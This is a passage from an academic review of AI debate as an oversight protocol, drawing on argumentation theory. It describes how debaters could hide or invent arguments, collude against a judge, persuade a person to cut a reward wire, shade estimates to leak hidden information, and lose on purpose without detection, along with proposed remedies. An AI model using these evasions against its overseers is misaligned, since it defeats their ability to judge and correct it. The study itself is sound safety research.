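Matthias Thimm's survey *Strategic Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2014) classifies games of this kind by their protocol, the players' awareness of each other's arguments, and the players' goals. Awareness of the opponent's arguments is unimportant under a strategy-proof rule, but under most other rules a player's best move depends on the opponent's likely reply.

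Rahwan and Larson illustrate this with a couple choosing between a football match and the ballet. He wants the match and she wants the ballet, but each would rather go to the other's event than stay at home. She can rule out the match by saying she is too ill to be outdoors. He can rule out the ballet by saying his ex-wife will be there. If both object, they stay at home. So if he is confident she will say she is ill, he should not mention his ex-wife.

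If they take turns, whoever speaks first gets their way. She can open by saying she is ill. He then has to withhold his own objection, because raising it would keep them both at home. She then proposes the ballet. The same plan works for him if he goes first.

To judge whether hiding or inventing an argument will help, a player needs a model of which arguments its opponent holds and what the opponent wants. The model may be wrong, and finding the best reply to it can take a lot of computation. Debaters trained by self-play have an unusual advantage because the opponent is a copy of themselves. Such a debater can predict which of its lies the opponent will be able to refute, which should discourage those lies, but it can also predict which ones the opponent will be unable to refute.

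### Paying players to be truthful

Fan and Toni (2016), in *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues*, secure honesty by adjusting the rewards rather than by restricting the graph, as the results so far do. In their example, a husband and wife are planning a dinner party. He will buy meat or fish, she will buy red or white wine, and each knows only their own preferences. They consider one combination at a time, in a dialogue built from assumption-based argumentation. A claim might be that meat with red wine is best for both, and the claim fails if either objects that they would prefer another combination. Each could hide a real objection or invent one.

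If the claim stands, each player receives the value they place on the combination. If it falls, each receives an "honesty reward" equal to the value of their own second choice, an idea Fan and Toni took from second-price auctions. For example, if the husband values his first choice at 3 and his second at 2, his honesty reward is 2.

- If the claim is about his first choice, he gets 3 if it stands and 2 if it falls, so he has no reason to invent an objection.
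- If it is about his second choice, he gets 2 either way and loses nothing by objecting truthfully.
- If it is about anything worse, he gains by objecting.

Honesty is therefore never worse for the husband than lying, whatever his wife does. Fan and Toni also prove that the reward can't be lower. If it were 1, he would hide his objection to his second choice and keep the 2.

This would be hard to copy in AI debate. To set the reward, someone has to know how much each player values their second choice, but the dialogue is meant to bring out those preferences. The lies in question are also about the players' own preferences, whereas a debater who misstates a fact about passports does so because it wants to win. A debater who cares only about winning has no second choice on which to base a reward.

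### A listener with time for two arguments

Economists had already studied debates in front of a third party. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models an uninformed listener who has to choose between two outcomes. Five aspects of the situation each favour one outcome or the other, and the correct outcome is the one favoured by at least three. Two debaters know all five aspects, and each wants its own outcome whatever the facts. Debaters can leave aspects out but cannot lie, so each can raise only aspects that favour its own side.

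With enough time, the listener could ask one debater to show three favourable aspects, but Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments in the whole debate. They then look for the rule that leads the listener to the wrong outcome in the fewest of the 32 combinations of aspects.

| Form of debate | Fewest possible mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two arguments | 4 |
| Each debater presents one argument at the same time | 5 |
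| One debater presents an argument and the other answers it | 3 |

Even with a single speaker, a good rule depends on which favourable aspects the speaker presents, as well as how many. If any two are enough to win, the speaker wins wrongly in all ten combinations where exactly two of the five aspects are favourable. The best rule requires either two favourable aspects from 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. A speaker with three favourable aspects always has two in the same group, so it never loses unfairly. A speaker with only two wins in the four combinations where both are in the same group.

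When the second debater can answer the first, this rule is one of the best:

| The first debater raises | The second debater wins only by answering with |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

The rule looks arbitrary because aspects 1 and 3 do not count as answers to each other, even though all five aspects carry equal weight and none gives any information about the others. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has this feature.

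It makes sense because the listener can learn from what the second debater did not say. Suppose the first debater raises aspect 1 and the second answers with aspect 3. The second debater would have answered with aspect 2 if it could, so aspect 2 must also favour the first debater. The first debater therefore leads by two aspects to one and is right unless both remaining aspects favour the second, which gives it a 75% chance. If the second debater does answer with aspect 2, similar reasoning puts the first debater's chance at only 20%, though a listener who only counted points would see a tie in both cases.

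People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent shows that it has got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to mention only one city where it has improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, though nothing in the question makes Manila better evidence. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that responding to Bangkok with Cairo would sound like an admission that education had got worse in Manila too.

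Simple rules of this sort are much less accurate than the optimal one. A rule that a listener could put into words, such as "answer a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city and any other city with another", leads to seven mistakes. Asking one speaker for two cities from the same group leads to only four. If the judge can follow only simple rules, a second debater may make the judge less accurate.

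Rahwan and Larson consider the grounded extension a more natural test than these tables because it takes account of which arguments attack which. Their point is fair for disputes in which arguments conflict, since Glazer and Rubinstein's five aspects are simply added together. But Glazer and Rubinstein's model shows how often the listener is wrong, which an argumentation framework alone does not.

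They also mention a version that makes no mistakes. The first debater claims, without proof, that three aspects are in its favour. The second debater wins if it can show that one of these claims is false. If the first debater is right, it can name three aspects that do favour it and win. If it is wrong, at most two aspects favour it, so any list of three contains a false claim, which the second debater exposes. The listener checks only one aspect. Allowing the first debater to lie removes every error, for the same reason that stating all the bits at once solves the exclusive-or problem.

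### An opponent who knows what the debater is hiding

In the chain of four arguments, whether a debater gains by hiding one depends on what the opponent knows. Suppose Bob defends Bali and knows that the expedited service has closed. If Alice, who defends Alaska, does not know this, Bob wins by hiding it. If both are copies of the same model with the same information, Alice announces the closure herself, and Bob gains nothing by staying silent.

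The same holds for many other frameworks. Suppose that Bob wins if Bali is in the grounded extension and Alice wins otherwise, and that no argument is connected to Bali by both an odd and an even number of attacks. Arguments at an odd distance can then only hurt Bali, so Alice announces them, and those at an even distance can only help it, so Bob announces them. Together they announce every argument that affects whether Bali is in the extension, so the extension is the same as if both had been fully open, even though each has hidden whatever it could.

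The grounded rule is not strategy-proof in this case, since Bob would still like to hide the closure. But oversight requires the right outcome and does not require every debater to be candid. Rivalry can produce that outcome as long as each debater knows the arguments that help its side. Debaters who share all their knowledge meet this condition.

This can go wrong in several ways. An argument connected to the answer by both odd and even paths may help or hurt a debater depending on which other arguments are raised, so each debater may have reason to withhold it. A fact that neither debater knows stays out of the graph. Debaters can also run out of time, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, where they know everything and still cannot bring the listener's mistakes below three.

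Shared knowledge also deters debaters from inventing arguments, but only if the judge accepts the refutation. If Bob makes up an expedited service, Alice can say that it does not exist, and the judge has to decide whom to believe. In Rahwan and Larson's model, nobody disputes whether one argument attacks another. Debaters who write free text can dispute this, and Bob may insist that the closure affects only renewals and so does not count against his argument.

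### Why the rewards have to be zero-sum

All this relies on Alice wanting to expose what Bob hides, which is why Irving and colleagues gave the debaters opposite rewards. In a forum post, *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík warns that well-meant changes to the rewards could remove this incentive. Two such changes are penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate and rewarding both when both give good answers. Either might make a discussion between people more productive.

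He imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by five percentage points, but there is a 10% risk that it will confuse the judge. Suppose that each debater starts with a 50% chance of winning, and that pointing out the flaw raises this to 55% only if the judge is not confused.

| If the judge is confused | Debater's expected score if it stays silent | If it points out the flaw |
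|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw, worth half a win to each side | 50% | 54.5% |
| Both debaters lose | 50% | 49.5% |

The judge hears about the flaw under the zero-sum rule, but under the other rule neither debater wants to raise it, and they can keep it quiet without any agreement. If the debaters can also increase the total reward they share, they have a reason to work together against the judge. Fan and Toni's honesty reward has this drawback because both players receive it whenever a claim fails.

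Giving debaters opposite rewards may not stop them from cooperating either. A commenter on the post imagines that a person rewards one debater by pressing a button. Because pressing the button always sends a current through a wire during training, one debater may learn to want the button pressed while the other learns to want no current in the wire. They can then cooperate by persuading the person to cut the wire and press the button, which gives both what they want.

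Different beliefs can have the same effect. In Kovařík's example, one person thinks something is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, so both are happy for the first person to eat it. Kovařík replies that copies of one model should mostly share beliefs and goals, and that a system that wants to interfere with its own reward mechanism is a danger with or without debate. The first reply depends on how similar the debaters remain after training. The second is correct, but it means debate needs some other method to make winning the argument the only thing a debater wants.

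### Bias that the opponent has no reason to challenge

Even in a strictly zero-sum debate, the opponent has no reason to object to something that doesn't affect who wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* measures how far a debater can exploit this in debates with uncertain human judgements, where Alice estimates a probability at each step and Bob may challenge her estimate.

The paper describes a case in which Alice also wants to convey the answer to a yes-or-no question outside the task, such as whether poor maintenance damaged a bridge. She shifts each of her estimates by an amount Δ, upwards if the answer is yes and downwards if it is no. The first theorem shows that if Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the full procedure would support her claim. Here d is 150K, where K measures how sensitive the final answer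 is to changes in the judgements. When K is 1, she can shift every estimate by almost 1/2,400 and still win about as often as before.

Another theorem gives a lower bound on how much the record reveals about the hidden question. Apart from a constant factor, it is

h × min(1, Δ²T),

where T is the number of steps and h is the judge's initial uncertainty about the hidden question, measured in bits. The bound applies when every step is really uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%. Because Δ is squared, a tiny bias needs a very long debate. At 1/2,400, Δ²T does not reach 1 until the task has nearly six million steps. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long automated tasks than for a debate a person could read, though it does not rule out faster ways of leaking information.

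Alice doesn't need to shade her estimates if the task has several correct answers. In another of the paper's examples, a program has to find any marked entry in a long list. Three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and the hidden question is which half. A program that picks a marked entry at random always gives a correct answer, but its choice comes from the fuller half three quarters of the time. It could reveal still more by favouring one half in its search.

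The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge the average error over the last W steps. If Alice keeps up a bias of 1/(d√W) or more, she then wins at most 1 in 150 debates, while an unbiased debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. W must exceed 256 for the challenge to catch any bias that the first theorem allows, and halving the bias threshold requires a W four times as large.

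## Whether an honest debater can find and finish the winning argument

A debater with no reason to hide or invent anything can still lose, because it may fail to find the winning argument or to finish it. How often this happens depends on how hard it is to choose what to say. This is a separate problem from how much work it takes to evaluate a finished graph of arguments, or for the judge to reach a verdict. In an argument game, a program gives the verdict by evaluating the graph, so judging and evaluation take the same work. In AI debate, the judge may have to check only one step, as in doubly-efficient debate, while the debaters do nearly all the work.

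### Evaluating a finished graph

Deciding whether an argument is in the grounded extension is easy, in the sense that the problem belongs to P. For a thousand arguments, the step-by-step calculation needs at most a thousand rounds, and each round checks at most a million attacks.

Deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is harder. It does exactly when some admissible set contains it. Such a set is quick to check, but a thousand arguments form about 10³⁰¹ sets, so finding one may take a very long search. *Strategic Argumentation*, a survey by Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), lists this problem as NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest in NP.

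Showing that an argument belongs to every preferred extension is harder still. This requires showing that, for every admissible set, there is an admissible set that includes it and contains the argument. Questions of this "for every, there is" form make up a class called Π₂ᵖ, and this question is among the hardest in it. A designer who wants judging to take little computation therefore has a good reason to use the grounded extension.

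### Choosing what to say

Players also have to decide which arguments to put into the graph. In 2014, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues studied how hard this choice is when neither player knows what the other could say, in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*. In an example they borrow, a prosecutor tells a murder suspect that his identity card lay near the scene, and the suspect replies that someone had stolen it. The prosecutor adds that nobody else was nearby, and the suspect says that he was at a certain facility at the time. But the facility admits nobody without an identity card, so the prosecutor can now use the suspect's second defence to argue that the card had not been stolen. The suspect could not have foreseen this without knowing what the prosecutor knew about the facility.

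In one formal argumentation game, both players know the facts, and each has private rules for drawing conclusions. On its turn, a player must publish some of its rules so that its side of the dispute follows from everything published so far, and it loses if it cannot. Both players can use any published rule.

Two small sets of rules show why the choice is difficult. Governatori and colleagues write the rules with letters, but the rules fit the holiday dispute, where Bob again argues for Bali and Alice argues against it.

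| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Facts both players know | Bali is warm. The traveller's cousin lives there. The traveller has one week free. | Bali is warm. The flight leaves at dawn. It is storm season. |
| Bob's private rules | If it is warm, go. If a cousin lives there, the traveller can stay with the cousin. If the traveller can stay with the cousin, go. | If it is warm, go. If the flight leaves at dawn, it will be on time. |
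| Alice's private rules | Anyone who stays with the cousin must stay two weeks. If the visit takes two weeks and the traveller has one, don't go. | In storm season, the flight will be late. If a dawn flight is late, it misses its connection, so don't go. |

With the first set, Bob should say only that Bali is warm. Alice cannot use her rules, because nothing establishes that the traveller would stay with the cousin. If Bob adds the cousin as a second reason, he supplies the premise she needs. The rules then support both going and not going. Because the logic is sceptical, it draws neither conclusion, and Bob loses his claim.

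With the second set, Bob should say everything. If he says only that Bali is warm, Alice answers that the flight will be late and will miss its connection. But if he has also said that dawn flights are on time, her answer fails, because whether the flight will be late is then undecided, and in this logic an undecided statement cannot support an objection.

Bob cannot tell which of these situations he is in without knowing Alice's rules, so neither saying little nor saying everything is safe. Saying too much is the worse mistake, though, because he cannot take back a mention of the cousin, whereas he can add a missing rule about the flight on his next turn.

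Even finding a move that works for the moment is hard. Governatori and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player has any selection of rules that would establish its claim. Checking one selection takes time proportional to the number of rules, but a player with thirty private rules has about a billion possible selections.

Governatori and colleagues' 2021 survey outlines a simple proof that finding a winning argument can be NP-hard. Suppose a player can argue for "yes" or "no" on each of thirty matters, but must pick one because arguing for both leaves the matter undecided. Public rules state that each of many conditions holds if at least one of three specified answers is established, and that the player's claim follows if all the conditions hold. Picking answers that establish the claim then amounts to solving 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

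The logic in the 2014 paper is slightly less cautious than the grounded extension. Under the grounded extension, the undecided question about the flight would keep Bali out, whatever Bob said about dawn flights. The survey shows that choosing a move is NP-complete under the grounded extension too. So although a program can evaluate any graph quickly, the players who supply the graph may face a search that no known method shortens.

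This result concerns the worst case. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that the problems people meet in practice may be easier, and a debater with long training might usually find a good move without an exhaustive search, as chess programs do. The difficulty affects both players, so it does not favour the liar. But the winner may be the side that happened to find its best combination of arguments, rather than the side with the better case.

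### Whether cheating is too hard to be worthwhile

Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, asks whether this difficulty could be useful. Research on elections had suggested that voters might not try to manipulate a result if working out how took too much computation. Maher applies the idea to games in which two players take turns adding private arguments to a shared graph. Neither may retract an argument, so an argument loses its force only when other arguments attack it. A player who can't achieve its aim by the end of its turn loses.

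Maher has in mind lawyers who may betray their clients. Two lawyers might collude by agreeing in advance who will win, while appearing to argue as normal. Or one might spy on the other to learn all of their arguments. He calls a game resistant to such corruption if exploiting the corruption is computationally harder than playing honestly.

| Task under the grounded extension | Complexity |
|---|---|
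| Tell whether an argument is accepted | In P |
| Find a move that achieves one's aim | NP-complete |
| Arrange a game that the chosen player wins | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Use stolen knowledge to beat every possible reply | PSPACE-complete |

Colluders have to find a sequence of moves after which the loser cannot win with any selection of its remaining arguments. Questions of this form, which ask whether some choice works against every response, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. A spy has to prepare for every possible reply to each successive move, as in the debates that correspond to PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that each task in the table is harder than the one above it. If they are right, the grounded game resists both kinds of corruption. Maher finds that some games with other standards of acceptance do not resist collusion.

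An example in the 2021 survey shows how a debater could lose on purpose. Bob argues for a trip to Bali, Alice says that the passport will be late, Bob mentions the expedited service, and Alice wins by saying that the service has closed. If Alice wants to lose, she can add on her first turn that the expedited service has since reopened. Bob then wins because her own statement defeats her claim that the service has closed.

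An auditor could catch some fixed games, in which a player loses on purpose, by forbidding players to publish more than they need for their aim. Governatori and colleagues report that an honest player never does worse by following such a rule. But they show that no set of fair rules can expose every fixed game. Sometimes an honest player has two permitted moves and cannot tell which one leads to a win and which to a loss. A dishonest player can pick the losing move, and the auditor has no grounds to object.

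If players could retract arguments, an honest player could undo such a mistake, but the game would need a rule to stop players from retracting and repeating the same arguments forever. According to the survey, choosing a move would still be just as hard.

Computational complexity would do little to stop an AI debater from losing on purpose. The theorems show that some games are hard to rig, but a debater can often lose easily by withholding a good reply that nobody knows it has. Maher's rules require a player who has a move to make one, but an auditor can enforce this only by inspecting the player's private arguments. Buhl and colleagues face the same obstacle when they try to rule out exploration hacking, because they cannot simply look up which counterarguments a model is withholding.

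### How many moves a win takes

A player may also know the winning argument but be unable to finish it if the rules make the game too long. In the standard grounded game, the proponent has to answer every attack in a separate line of play. Suppose two objections attack the proponent's claim and one reply defeats both. Two more objections attack that reply, another reply defeats both, and so on for twenty layers, until the last reply has no attacker. The graph contains only 61 arguments, but the number of lines doubles with each layer. A complete winning strategy therefore has 2²⁰ lines, slightly more than a million, most of which repeat the same few arguments.

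Caminada's *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* describes a game that avoids this repetition by letting players rely on points they have already settled. The proponent can only claim that an argument has to be accepted. The opponent can claim that an attacking argument might still stand, concede a point, or withdraw an objection. The opponent must concede a claim after withdrawing every objection to it, and must withdraw an objection after conceding an argument that attacks it.

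In the holiday dispute, Bob says Bali has to be accepted, and Alice says the passport might be late. Bob replies that the expedited service has to be accepted. Nothing attacks that argument, so Alice concedes it, withdraws the passport objection and then concedes Bali. The game takes six moves to settle three arguments.

Caminada proves that the number of moves is always twice the number of arguments the players use if the proponent answers each objection with the argument that entered the grounded extension at the earliest step. The twenty-layer dispute therefore takes 122 moves instead of a million lines of play. This strategy also lets the proponent win with any argument in the extension, whatever the opponent does. In the earlier game by Caminada and Podlaszewski, an opponent could sometimes block such a win by raising objections in an awkward order.

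Designers of AI debates can learn from this to keep a record of what both sides have accepted, so that nobody has to argue for it twice. AI debate already avoids the million lines of argument by following only one, but the result then depends on the debaters choosing the right one. Caminada's game covers the whole dispute and is still short, but it assumes that the players can already see which argument defeats each objection.

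### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested AI debate with people as debaters and judges, and changed the rules to fix several problems. Debate could still fail because a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the debaters to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument, had no remedy for it, and thought it might seriously limit what debate could achieve.

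Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a hundred-step argument in which exactly one step is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from other evidence, but when the judge asks him to point to the error, he can only guess. A random guess finds the error 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, he attacks a sound step and Alice looks honest.

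A judge who could check each step directly would check all hundred. But if each step needs its own argument, and Alice supports each one with another hundred steps, Bob has to guess correctly twice, and his chance falls to 1 in 10,000. With three levels, it falls to 1 in a million.

For example, quick tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 300-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 150-digit primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a hundred ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs the test and knows that one of her hundred statements is false, but he would have to find the factor to say which. Nobody knows how to do that quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice does not need to know the factor either. Splitting a false count until the error is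 obvious works for small numbers, but it fails here because Bob cannot tell which half to follow.

Bob could truthfully tell the judge that the argument contains an error and that he does not know where. But a dishonest Bob would say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct. If the judge accepts this complaint, nobody can win with a long argument, even a sound one. If the judge rejects it, a liar can win by making the argument long enough.

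In an obfuscated argument, everything is already public, but neither debater knows where the flaw is. Bob would gain nothing from learning what Alice knows, because she does not know which step is false either. Stalling in feature debate is a different problem, because there the honest debater knows what to say but runs out of turns. The problem that Governatori and colleagues studied is also different. There, a player does not know what the opponent could say, so a debater in the murder dispute would benefit from learning the opponent's private rules. Once the arguments are public, a program can evaluate them easily.

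In self-play training, the debaters are copies of one model and have much the same information, which removes most of the uncertainty about what the opponent could say. Each debater must still search for the best combination of its own arguments. And if a model cannot find a flaw in an argument, a copy of it probably cannot either.

An argumentation framework also hides this problem, because it records which attacks exist but not how hard they are to find. If nobody finds the attack on a false step, the step stands, just as the claim about the expedited service stands when nobody mentions that the service has closed.

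### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. It changes what Bob has to do. Instead of finding the error, he only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice states an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
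3. Alice chooses one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that the judge can check.

In the hundred-step case, Bob can give every step of Alice's confusing argument a probability of 99%. That is a fair estimate if one unknown step is false, and it is compatible with the conclusion being wrong. Alice then has to name a step on which he is mistaken. Since she does not know where the flaw is, whatever step she picks is true about 99% of the time, as Bob estimated.

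The same move by Bob can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose all hundred steps are true, and a dishonest Bob again gives each a 99% chance of being true and denies the conclusion. Alice can say that every estimate is too low, but each is off by only one percentage point, and checking a few steps will not show the difference between 99% and 100%.

Prover-estimator debate guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A hundred-step chain is unstable because small doubts about every step are enough to overturn the conclusion. The protocol prevents a liar from winning with such a chain, but an honest debater can't rely on one either.

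In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out two further weaknesses. First, Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on how Alice plays. Each dishonest plan has a reply that beats it, but Bob has to find that reply, and it may fail against a different plan. Second, the guarantee is an average over many questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them.

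### A protocol that penalises fragile arguments

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, designed a protocol that covers the same class of problems without these two weaknesses. It works as follows:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply the original claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how easily a few false answers could overturn the result. If the argument is more fragile than an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
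3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the result.
4. They repeat these steps with the claim Bob picked. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

In one example, an AI system doing social science has to defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 relevant papers are sound and support it. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so the number of false answers needed by Alice, the debater defending the assumption, depends on how many supporting papers she claims.

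| Papers Alice says support her | False answers she needs if her claim is wrong | Bob's chance of picking one at random | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | At least 50 | 51% | 2 |
| 66 | At least 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | At least 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | At least 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives each argument's fragility, ρ, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. Bob can choose his probabilities so that, for any set of false answers that changes the result, he picks one of them with a chance of at least 1/ρ. If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice may argue from 66 papers but not from 55. The hundred-step chain has a fragility of 100.

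The claims do not have to count equally. Suppose a conclusion requires one essential fact and a majority of the 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support her. Bob should then check the essential fact about one time in five, even though it is only one of a hundred claims. This gives him about a 20% chance of catching a lie, whether Alice lied about the fact or the papers. The single-adviser method of Chen and colleagues needs a similar kind of robustness, but in the special case where every judgement has the same weight.

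When the argument has several levels, Bob has to pick a false claim at each one. With a limit of 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. Alice always wins if she is honest, so a single loss shows that she lied. If she does lie, 191 debates give a 95% chance of at least one loss. If each claim divides into 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

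Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. An honest Alice always wins if she has a sturdy argument. An honest Bob does not need to learn Alice's habits, because his probabilities depend only on the structure of her argument, and enough repetitions will expose any false claim. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

Bob also has to understand only how Alice's claims fit together. He no longer has to know which of them are false, the requirement that defeats him in an obfuscated argument. Alice has to do more, because she must answer every smaller claim correctly at each level the debate reaches.

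An honest Alice still loses if her argument is true but fragile. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since people should distrust an argument that relies on vague human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for a literature review but less so for a mathematical proof, in which every step is essential. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but it can't check a long informal chain of reasoning in the same way. Offering a second chain for the same conclusion does not help, because a false conclusion requires a false step in each. Two chains of a hundred steps may contain only two false steps between them, so checking one step at random still finds an error only 1% of the time.

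Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. When the best available argument has a fragility of ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ queries. This holds even if Bob is honest and shares everything with the judge. They suggest that a better protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or assume something about how people make their judgements.

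The same question can have both fragile and sturdy arguments, so a debater can sometimes avoid fragility by arguing differently. Alice's division of possible factors into a hundred ranges is as fragile as any other hundred-step chain, even when her number is prime. But the Miller–Rabin test, a quick test for primes, tries a number against many smaller ones. A prime passes every trial, while an odd number that is not prime fails at least three quarters of them. If Alice falsely claims that her odd number passes every trial, one random check will expose the error at least 75% of the time. Mathematicians had to discover that test, and nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for overseeing AI systems have a comparably sturdy argument.

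## Whether judges weigh arguments as the theories assume

Argument games replace the judge with a fixed rule, and the theorems about AI debate replace the judge with a program or an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Real judges may not behave like any of these. Some researchers have shown people small sets of conflicting arguments and compared their verdicts with what the formal rules prescribe. Others have asked people and models to judge whole debates and measured how often they chose the right answer.

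### Recovery from an attack

The simplest test concerns reinstatement by a single unattacked reply, where the standard versions of Dung's theory agree that the original argument recovers completely.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this on 20 people whom they approached in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. (A "semantics" is a rule for choosing which arguments to accept.) One of their six sets of arguments was about a car:

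- A: The battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt.
- B: Alex's battery was new today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery was not new.

Participants rated argument A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 when they saw A alone, 4.0 when they also saw B, which attacks A, and 5.2 when they saw both along with the reply to B. The reply restored only 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost to the attack.

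Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection made people think of others. They advise designers of persuasive software to avoid topics that might raise an objection, even one the software can answer. If the same effect occurs in AI debate, a dishonest debater gains a little from each false objection, even when the honest debater refutes it.

The study's own data suggest that participants may have been reasoning sensibly. When 18 other people were asked how far C undermined the objection, B, their confidence in B's conclusion fell only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true". They had not rejected B, which is reasonable, since Alex could have changed the battery at home. Someone who still half believes an objection has good reason not to trust the original argument fully.

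Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the test online. The 103 people who completed it gave A an average rating of 5.61 alone and 5.21 after the attack and reply. Showing a second group all three arguments at once made little difference. Explaining the general rules to a third group beforehand raised the ratings but did not remove the gap. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn that participants may understand such examples differently from the people who wrote them, and doubt that evidence about how people argue can settle how people should argue. How people respond still matters for AI debate, because their verdicts determine the debaters' rewards.

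In a second study, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared the simple case with one in which the grounded and preferred extensions differ. In the second case, someone argues that Cody cannot escape by flying, because Cody does not fly. An opponent replies that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. There are two other arguments that Cody is not a bird, one because Cody is a rabbit and the other because Cody is a cat. These two attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. But the original argument belongs to both preferred extensions, since Cody is not a bird in either case. People restored the original argument about as much as they did when a single, undisputed argument defended it, which fits the preferred extensions better.

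### Larger graphs

Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, with 60 arguments in all. They asked 61 students to imagine looking for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. Each argument reported where one islander said the treasure was, and many added that another islander was not trustworthy, which counted as an attack. The students saw the text and a drawing of the graph. They marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", discussed their answers in groups of about three, and then answered again on their own.

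Cramer and Guillaume compared the final answers with six semantics. The table shows the three that matter most here. Guessing would match about 33% of answers.

| Semantics | Match with all 61 students | Match with the 27 who used a more demanding strategy |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |

CF2 drops Dung's requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. It divides the graph into clusters in which a chain of attacks leads from every argument to every other. It starts with the clusters that nothing outside attacks and accepts as many arguments in them as it can without a conflict. It then removes the arguments in other clusters that the accepted ones attack, and continues with the clusters that remain.

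Suppose Greg says Hans is a liar, Hans says Irina is, and Irina says Greg is. All three also call Jenny a liar, and Jenny calls Karl a liar. Dung's theory accepts nobody here, because none of the first three can defend themselves without a contradiction. CF2 accepts Karl, because Jenny is a liar whichever of the three one trusts. In an earlier study, Cramer and Guillaume found that people's answers on a graph with a three-way cycle fitted CF2 better than the preferred extensions.

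CF2 and the grounded extension nearly tied overall, but the students used two different strategies. Of the 49 who answered consistently, 22 followed the grounded extension, apparently by marking an argument "undecided" whenever there was any reason for doubt. This matched the grounded extension because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. The other 27 worked through the conflicts, and CF2 predicted their answers best.

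The grounded extension fitted people's answers better in this study than in the earlier ones. Cramer and Guillaume think the harder graphs and unfamiliar setting led more people to take the easy option of leaving arguments undecided. A judge in AI debate doesn't have that option, because one side has to win. The students also had a drawing of every attack, whereas a judge has to find the attacks in the text.

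In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found that people agreed with the formal theory in most cases, and that the exceptions seemed to come from people's prior knowledge of the subject. A designer therefore cannot assume that a judge will reach the same verdict as either argument game, even when everyone agrees on the graph.

### Judges who have not read the text

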